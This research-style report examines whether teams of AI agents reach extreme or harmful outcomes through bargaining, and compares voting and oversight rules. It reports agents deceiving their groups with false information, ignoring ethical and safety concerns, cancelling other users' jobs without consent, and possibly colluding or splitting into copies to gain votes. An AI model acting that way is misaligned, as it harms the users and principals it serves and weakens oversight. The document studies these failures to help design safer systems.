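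*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a classic polarisation experiment and found almost no shift. Four agents started with ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to 3. They discussed a question until they agreed, then each gave their own rating again. Across 24 combinations of model and wording, the average rating fell by 0.09 points, towards the middle of the scale. In 21 of the 24, the group's final average was between 1 and 2, close to the starting average of 1.5.

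More discussion did not make the groups more extreme. When Liu and colleagues told agents that they preferred to say what they really thought, the agents talked two and a half times as much but reached similar ratings. Telling them that they disliked delaying the group lowered the final average by a further 0.23 points. But the results depended on wording, and one description of the participants produced an average shift of −0.44.

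The two experiments' results may differ because Keshmirian and colleagues let the models form their own opinions, while Liu and colleagues assigned them starting positions on a scale with an obvious middle.

On yes-or-no questions, which have no middle position, groups tend to return to the underlying model's view. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,754 questions about ethics and the news. Each agent received some of the relevant facts and an assigned answer, yes or no. After three rounds of discussion, 59% to 76% of the groups' majority answers matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly. The rate depended on the model, the topic and who could see whose messages. Random answers would match about half the time, so the tendency is moderate.

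The groups also lost between 22% and 72% of the most important facts, largely because of the discussion itself. When GPT-4.1 agents answered news questions for three rounds without seeing one another's messages, they lost 19% of these facts, compared with 68% when every agent could see every message. A pull towards the model's own view can lead two opposed agents to agree without either getting anything in return, so agreement alone does not show that they bargained.

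A single dishonest agent can also strongly influence a group. Wan and colleagues gave one GPT-4.1 agent a false version of a news story and an answer opposed to the other agents'. The false information appeared in 59% of the groups' final answers, even though GPT-4.1 could recognise all of it as false when it had the full article. This resembles drift towards the most extreme member, but the dishonest agent relied on persuasion and had no special votes, vetoes or anything to trade.

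### A leader who disagreed with the advisers

An extreme member can also get its way by making the final decision. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated a set of foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o agents in place of people. In some groups, one agent led and the others advised.

One of these groups discussed a trade proposal from China. The advisers distrusted China's record on intellectual property and its currency, and pushed for safeguards. The group developed a plan for gradual tariff cuts with American-led oversight and automatic penalties. The leader ended up supporting the proposal more strongly than any adviser did.

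The leader had favoured the proposal from the beginning and didn't need the advisers' consent, so this is not good evidence of a bargain, even though the advisers got their safeguards and the leader got the proposal. It is also a single transcript that the researchers selected as an illustration.

In the transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined, agents rarely changed their minds, perhaps because they were instructed to stay in character. The simulated groups were also not consistently more united than human ones. On a scale where 0 means everyone gives the same answer, average disagreement about the trade proposal was 0.013 in leaderless groups of agents and 0.042 in matching human groups. On a choice between a safe and a risky response to an epidemic, average disagreement was 0.203 for the agents and 0.130 for the people.

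### Better business results, weaker ethics

A group may also produce a result that its principal would consider extreme because its members pursue one goal and neglect another. Shen and colleagues compared single agents with organisations of agents on two software-writing tasks and ten consulting proposals, such as a plan to raise a regional bank's profits. A model graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on how well they followed the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

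With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations' proposals scored 2.92 points lower on ethics than the single agents' did. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ethics score was about 0.48 lower and their business score was 0.55 higher. Single agents refused more requests, which earned them high ethics scores, but this explains only about a fifth of the gap. Among proposals that did what the client asked, the organisations still scored 2.27 points (1.59 standard deviations) lower. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their source also found the organisations' work less ethical, giving it an average of 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.72 for the single agents' work.

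Some of the agents' behaviour looked like coalition politics. When an agent raised ethical concerns, others ignored its emails and then stopped writing to it. In a news-recommendation task, one agent had written a more balanced method itself but approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation. This resembles how American industries left one another's tariffs alone in 1930. But Shen and colleagues don't describe the agents offering or receiving anything in return. They attribute the gap mainly to the division of work, because an agent that only prepares financial projections may never consider the ethics of the whole plan.

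The gap also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consulting tasks and the task of deciding which patients to treat for sepsis, but it was as large as before in the news task. GPT models showed little or no gap, partly because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone.

### Nobody responsible for safety

Srinivasan and colleagues measured the same kind of gap in newer models and tested what would close it. For the earlier sepsis task, the table compares the share of cases caught by the teams' programs with the share caught by a single agent's programs.

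| Model | Difference in sepsis cases caught, team minus single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | −59 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 |

The test included 28 patients with sepsis, so a 59-point difference means the team's program missed 16 or 17 more of them. The most capable model had the largest gap here but the smallest on another task. Together with the small gap that Shen and colleagues found for Opus 4.5, this suggests that it is hard to predict a team's behavior from its model's age or ability.

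People in a group sometimes leave a problem for someone else to solve, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check whether the finished program was safe. When they noticed a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job.

Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably make teams as safe as single agents, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Naming one coder as safety lead worked well with three of the five models. The only reliable remedy was to name a safety lead and also have the manager write a document of safety requirements, after which teams on all five models performed about as safely as single agents.

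The gap shrank when the researchers gave one agent responsibility, which is good evidence that neglect caused much of it. It is less clear how much responsibility contributed to the combined remedy's success, because the document also made agents more cautious in general.

### One agent for each user

Paliskara and colleagues came closer to studying bargaining, because their agents served different users. They tested the agents on the shared computing budget described earlier, a queue for adding changes to a software project, a fully booked clinic, and group orders and bookings. The table compares a single agent serving every user with teams of agents that could communicate with each other.

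| Setting | Opus 5, separate agents | Opus 5, shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Software queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic | 70% | 85% | 45% | 60% |

The budget and queue figures measure how much of the best possible value each arrangement achieved. The clinic figures measure how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who had to move got a new one, in scenarios where information about each patient arrived over several calls. In the group orders and bookings, the shared agent fulfilled one user's particular request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

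Paliskara and colleagues also ran teams without private messages, which is the closest these studies come to testing deals. Messages helped Opus 5 teams with the computing budget, raising their score from 7% to 30%. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without messages and 70% with them. Neither result is strong evidence about bargaining, because messages also carry information and take up the agents' attention. The clinic agents could also read shared notes about patients even without messages.

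The clinic failures seem to come more from poor follow-through than from bad bargains. Opus 5 agents often booked an urgent patient for a later day when they should have moved a routine appointment. The researchers told the agents not to settle for an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending a call. These instructions raised Opus 5's success rate across all the clinic scenarios from 71% to 95%, above the shared agent's 84%. The instructions would probably have helped less if the agents had been trading appointments with one another.

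In the computing-budget experiment, GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so an action that hurts one user can raise the group's total. A low total also doesn't prove that every user was worse off, so researchers would have to compare results user by user to show that a team's result was Pareto inferior to the shared agent's.

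### Does any study isolate bargaining?

None of these studies isolates bargaining as the cause of an extreme result. The table shows which sense of "extreme" is most relevant to each study.

| Study | Closest sense of "extreme" | Best-supported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pokharel and Dantu | Overshoot, but in confidence and not in what members want | Shared bias, for one model |
| Keshmirian and colleagues | Overshoot, compared with the same model's ratings alone | Persuasion or shared bias |
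| Liu and colleagues | Drift, which hardly occurred | None needed |
| Wan and colleagues | Drift towards the model's own view or a dishonest agent | Shared bias and persuasion |
| Zhu and colleagues | Drift, in a single transcript | The leader's authority |
| Shen and colleagues | One-sided result that may harm the principal, with no concession in return | Neglect |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | One-sided result that may harm the principal, with no concession in return | Neglect |
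| Paliskara and colleagues | Possibly Pareto inferior | Poor coordination and neglect |

An experiment could isolate the effect of bargaining by keeping the discussion the same and removing only the opportunity to trade. Two agents with conflicting goals would discuss testing and database access in every run, and both would have to agree to any change. In half of the runs they could change both settings, and in the other half they would know from the start that database access was fixed at its default. If testing went to an extreme only when the agents could also change database access, a deal would be the likely cause. If testing went to the same extreme in both halves, a deal would not have been necessary.

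## Which decision rules make extreme outcomes less likely?

The designer of a composite system can choose how its members vote, which issues they settle together and who can block a deal, even without knowing whether they will bargain. These choices affect which kinds of extreme outcome are likely. A rule that stops members from making one another worse off may still produce one-sided settlements. Most of the evidence comes from theory and from experiments with people.

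### Votes that members can save

Members trade votes partly because, with one vote per issue, they have no other way to give more weight to the issues they care about most. Under a rule called storable votes, each member gets a stock of votes and decides how many to cast on each yes-or-no issue. Casella and Macé compare this to trading votes with oneself.

Suppose the coding agent and the reviewing agent must choose one end of the scale on each of two issues, testing and database access. With one vote each per issue, they tie on both. If coin tosses break the ties, each agent's average loss is 20. With two storable votes each, the coding agent casts both on testing and the reviewing agent casts both on access, and each agent's loss falls to 10. They reach the same result as their logroll without having to make a deal or trust each other to keep it. That result is still one-sided, and the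 company still ships untested code.

*An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested the rule with students in California. Groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in a row. Each student had one ordinary vote per proposal, plus as many bonus votes as there were proposals. The study measured surplus, meaning how much of the possible improvement over settling disagreements at random each group achieved. Compared with ordinary voting, storable votes raised surplus by an average of 38% in groups of two and 4% in groups of six, but lowered it by 3% in groups of three.

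Groups of two gained the most because ordinary voting leaves all their disagreements tied. A group of three never ties, so ordinary voting already works well. Storable votes can also let one member of a group of three override the other two. Suppose two students use all their bonus votes on the first of two proposals and the third student saves both of hers. She then has three votes on the second proposal against their combined two, and wins even if she hardly cares about it.

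Most students simply cast more votes when they cared more. This was not exactly the best strategy, but their payoffs were still very close to the theory's predictions. AI agents might not need sophisticated strategies either. An agenda setter who chooses the order of the votes can gain an advantage, but in two models that Casella and Macé describe, the other members lose little.

### Making concentrated votes expensive

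Storable votes can reproduce the vote-trading paradox without any trades. In Riker and Brams's committee, each of the six proposals gives two members gains of 2 and 3, while the third member loses 4. If each member has six storable votes and casts three against each of the two proposals that would make it lose 4, all six proposals fail and everyone gets 0. Passing all six would have given each member 2.

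Quadratic voting discourages members from concentrating their votes in this way. Each member has a budget of points to spread over several issues, and casting *v* votes on an issue uses *v*² points. One vote uses 1 point and four votes use 16. If members believe that each extra vote is equally likely to change the result, their best strategy is to cast votes on each issue in proportion to how much they care about it.

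With 58 points, each committee member can cast 3 votes for each proposal worth 3 to it, 2 votes for each proposal worth 2, and 4 votes against each proposal from which it would lose 4. Every proposal then passes by 5 votes to 4. The table also shows the second version of the committee, in which opponents lose 8 instead of 4.

| Rule | Each member's payoff if opponents lose 4 | Each member's payoff if opponents lose 8 |
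|---|---|---|
| One vote per proposal | 2 | −6 |
| Storable votes, all cast against strongly opposed proposals | 0 | 0 |
| Quadratic votes, cast in proportion to preferences | 2 | 0 |

Only quadratic voting gives the highest possible total in both versions. But a member who knows how the others will vote can exploit it. In the original committee, member 1 could cast about one fewer vote for each of the four proposals it likes, and they would still pass. It could then defeat proposal Z with the points it saved, which would raise its payoff from 2 to 6 and lower the others' to 0 and −1.

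Casella and Sanchez (2021), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tested both rules on four propositions prepared for the 2016 California ballot, on subjects such as immigration and bilingual education. They asked 647 Californians how they would vote and how important each proposition was to them. About half then received one bonus vote, and the rest used a simplified form of quadratic voting.

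Neither rule changed the result on any proposition, so the researchers simulated 10,000 elections for each rule by repeatedly drawing voters from their samples. On average, storable votes captured 85% of the possible surplus, compared with 71% for majority voting in the same sample. Quadratic voting captured 98%, compared with 94% for majority voting in its sample. These differences were not statistically significant. Both rules also let some minorities win when they should have lost. Among simulations that used people's actual choices and had at least one minority victory, overall welfare fell in 28% with storable votes and 36% with quadratic voting.

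### Collusion and copied members

Quadratic voting gives members a new reason to make deals. In an example from Casella and Macé, two voters want the same results on two issues, but one plans to spend 4 points on the first issue and the other 4 points on the second, which would give each issue 2 votes. If both voters instead spend 1 point on each issue, each issue still gets 2 votes, and each voter has 2 points left to use elsewhere. This is close to a logroll, and agents that can message each other could easily arrange it.

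Copies are a bigger problem for AI systems than for human voters. Under quadratic voting, an agent that spends 16 points on an issue casts 4 votes. If it splits into four copies with 4 points each, the copies cast 8 votes in total, and if each copy gets its own 16 points, they cast 16. With storable votes, an agent gains nothing by splitting a fixed stock of votes among copies, but it does gain if every copy receives a new stock.

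A designer can reduce this problem by giving each owner or objective one budget and adding up the points from all its copies before converting them into votes. That requires knowing which agents are copies, and this may be difficult if they run on the same model with slightly different instructions.

### Separate votes or packages

Another defence against logrolling is to make members vote on each issue separately. Most American state constitutions have a single-subject rule, which limits each law to one subject. The equivalent in an AI system would be to approve each permission or software change separately.

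Separation blocks useful packages as well as harmful ones. Casella and Macé note that Joseph Kadane considered the opposite danger in 1972: proposals that do more harm than good may pass separately when they would fail as a package. The table shows three committees, each with three members and three proposals. Each proposal affects a different member most.

| Effect of each proposal | Separate majority votes | One majority vote on all three |
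|---|---|---|
| One member gains 5, the others lose 1 each | All fail, everyone gets 0 | Passes, everyone gets 3 |
| One member loses 5, the others gain 1 each | All pass, everyone gets −3 | Fails, everyone gets 0 |
| One member gains 3, the others lose 2 each | All fail, everyone gets 0 | Fails, everyone gets 0 |

One vote on everything does at least as well as separate votes in all three cases. The bottom row is Câmara and Eguia's example, in which the agenda setter got the whole programme passed by dividing it into three partial packages. A final vote on the combined result would have stopped this, because every member would have been worse off than under the default.

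Even with a final vote, a majority can approve a package that badly hurts everyone else, and members may accept a wasteful total if their only alternative is to get nothing. Relying on separate votes alone is also risky, because members can trade votes between issues.

### Random ballots in a moral parliament

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes a voting rule for the moral parliament, in which delegates represent rival moral theories. The delegates bargain, and then each votes for one option. An option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, as if someone drew a single ballot at random.

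Suppose 60 delegates value option A at 10 and B at 0, and 40 delegates value B at 10 and A at 0. Everyone values a compromise, C, at 8. Under majority rule, the 60 delegates choose A and have no reason to accept C. If one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome instead, and everyone votes for their favourite, the 60 delegates can expect a value of 6 and the other 40 can expect 4. All 100 delegates therefore prefer C to the random draw.

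The rule protects small groups from a majority that would otherwise get everything it wanted, but it also sometimes lets a small extreme group win. A member that held 5% of the votes and rejected every compromise would decide about 5% of issues, which is unacceptable if one of those decisions could do irreversible harm.

Newberry and Ord propose that the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. Because the delegates are imaginary, Newberry and Ord can assume they never discover the real rule, but they admit that real politicians would. AI agents that remember earlier decisions would probably discover it too, and the majority would then have no reason to compromise.

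Richard Ngo objects that random ballots reward members for opening with extreme positions. Suppose the 40 delegates threaten to vote for option D, which they like as much as B but which is worth −10 to the other 60. Without a deal, those 60 can then expect 2 instead of 6, so they may accept a compromise much closer to what the 40 want. The designer could keep options like D off the ballot, but whoever decides what to exclude would gain a lot of power.

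### Adding or multiplying utilities

A system could also score every option and choose the highest-scoring one. The table compares the sum of two members' utilities with their product, which the Nash bargaining solution uses. Both members get 0 by default.

| Option | Member 1 | Member 2 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
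| Coin toss between A and B | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 | 30.25 |

Adding the members' utilities favours A or B over the compromise, C, because one member's large gain can make up for the other's small one. Newberry and Ord argue that this makes adding prone to extreme outcomes. Multiplying the utilities favours C, because a low utility for either member pulls down the product. But if a system that multiplies can toss coins, it will prefer a toss between A and B to C.

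*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) discusses a donor who is unsure whether to spend money on fighting poverty or on animal welfare. Suppose the donor has 60% confidence in a theory that favours fighting poverty and 40% in one that favours helping animals, and each theory values every extra dollar for its cause equally. If the theories' scores are on the same scale, adding them, weighted by the donor's confidence, gives all the money to fighting poverty. Multiplying the weighted scores instead allows a 60–40 split, but it rates a lottery with a 60% chance of giving everything to fighting poverty and a 40% chance of giving everything to animal welfare as equally good. A designer who wants moderate outcomes would therefore also have to rule out lotteries.

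Multiplying handles copies better than quadratic voting does. If copies split their original member's weight, the result stays the same. If the designer mistakenly gives each copy full weight, copying one of two equal members raises that member's share of a cake from half to two-thirds.

The product also depends on which issues the members settle together. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, two moral theories disagree about two choices, and each has much more at stake in a different one. If the system settles the choices separately, it tosses a coin for each, and both theories get 0 on average. If it settles them together, each theory gives way on the choice where it has less at stake, and both get 9 out of a possible 10. Newberry and Ord describe a similar dilemma for the moral parliament: separate decisions can add up to a plan that is worse by every theory's standards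 than another available plan, but a single decision about everything would be too complex to make.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred one version of adding in their 2019 draft, but the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which method is better.

### Giving the principal a say

None of these rules protects a principal whose interests the members don't share. In the earlier bargain, two agents with linear utilities settled on 1 for testing, 0.5 for logging and 0 for access, although the company that ran them wanted 0.5 on every issue. The table shows how the result would change if the company had different powers, assuming a default of 0.5 on every issue.

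| Company's power | Settlement | Company's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the default | 1, 0.5, 0 | 33.3 |
| Has one of three votes on a package | 1, 0.5, 0 | 33.3 |
| Has one of three votes on each issue, with no vote trading | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| Has a veto | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

Setting the default does not help the company here because both agents prefer their deal to the default. It would help if the agents disagreed about what should replace the default. A seat protects the company when members vote on each issue separately, because the company's position is between the agents' positions and is therefore the median. But the agents can outvote the company if they combine the issues or trade votes.

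A veto gives the most protection, but only against results the company likes less than the default. Using it takes people's time, which the company may have set up the agents to save. The company could reserve its veto for irreversible decisions and for totals such as spending or the number of permissions, where overshoot is a particular risk. If it gives the veto to another agent, that agent becomes a member with its own objective and might trade the veto away. Naming a safety lead worked well in some software teams, but the agents in those teams had no conflicting goals.

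Requiring consent can also block good deals. Casella and Macé describe a model by Tomas Philipson and James Snyder in which a manager carries out vote sales only if every member of the majority agrees to sell. Suppose reversing a decision would gain two members 4 each and cost the three majority members 1, 1 and 5, for a net gain of 1. If the majority shares the payment equally, even a payment of 8, the two members' entire gain, gives each majority member only about 2.7, so the one who would lose 5 refuses.

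### Mediators and the power they gain

A mediator could instead look for deals that benefit the whole group. Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2012), in *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, studied a majority and a minority that could trade votes for money. In their theory, trading improves overall welfare if each group has a leader who bargains for all its members. In an open market, the minority wins too often, and welfare can be lower than without trading. Laboratory experiments supported both predictions.

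The market does badly because its result depends mainly on the member of each group who cares most, while a leader considers the whole group's interests. Designers could therefore let agents make deals only through representatives. However, the theory assumes that leaders know their members' interests and count them fully, which an AI representative might not do.

Mediators can also influence which agents take part. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz used data from bargaining between language models to calculate which of 13 models two self-interested users would choose to represent them. Limiting both users to some of Google's Gemini models raised their combined welfare by about 11%. Recommending particular pairs of models, and giving users vouchers if both followed the recommendation, raised it by about 30%. The vouchers cost about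 10% of the original welfare.

These figures are based on what rational users would do, and the researchers did not observe real users making the choice. The 11% gain also required leaving out one older Gemini model. With that model available, both users might have chosen it and been worse off in total than without a mediator.

The main objection to mediators is that they become agenda setters. Whoever drafts the deals, speaks for the principal or sets the default can steer the result, as the broker did in the simulated Flemish coalition talks. A designer can limit this power by letting members amend proposals, which reduced proposers' advantage in experiments with people. It would also be sensible not to reward a mediator for the number of deals it closes, because that would encourage it to divide and combine issues until a deal passed.

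### A test that builders could run

The evidence suggests a test for composite systems, though this is a proposal and not an established method. A builder would:

1. Ask each member to settle every issue alone, several times, and to rank a range of possible outcomes, including the default. The principal would rate the same outcomes separately.
2. Run the whole system many times with communication between members and many times without it, keeping the voting rule and the starting information the same.
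3. Compare the results with the members' own choices and rankings and with the principal's ratings.

| Problem | What the builder would look for |
|---|---|
| Overshoot | A setting or a total outside the range that members chose alone |
| Pareto-inferior outcome | A result that every member ranks below the default or another available outcome |
| Drift | Results that move towards one member's choice over repeated rounds |
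| Harm to the principal | A result that the principal rates below the default or below the results without communication |

Suppose three agents would use 20, 30 and 40 hours of computing time if each decided alone, and the system they form uses about 30 when they can't communicate. If the system uses 55 hours when they can communicate, it has overshot, because that is more than any of them would use alone. If its use rises from 30 to 39 hours over several rounds, it has drifted towards the agent that would use 40.

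Language models' answers vary between runs, so the builder should compare averages and use the same number of runs for each condition. Otherwise, the condition with more runs will tend to contain the most extreme result by chance.

The runs with and without communication could differ even if the members made no deal. The builder could check for a deal by fixing every issue but one at its default, as in the previous section, and seeing whether the extreme result disappears. If a member ranks the same outcomes differently each time, the builder can't tell whether a result left that member worse off, but can still check whether it harmed the principal.
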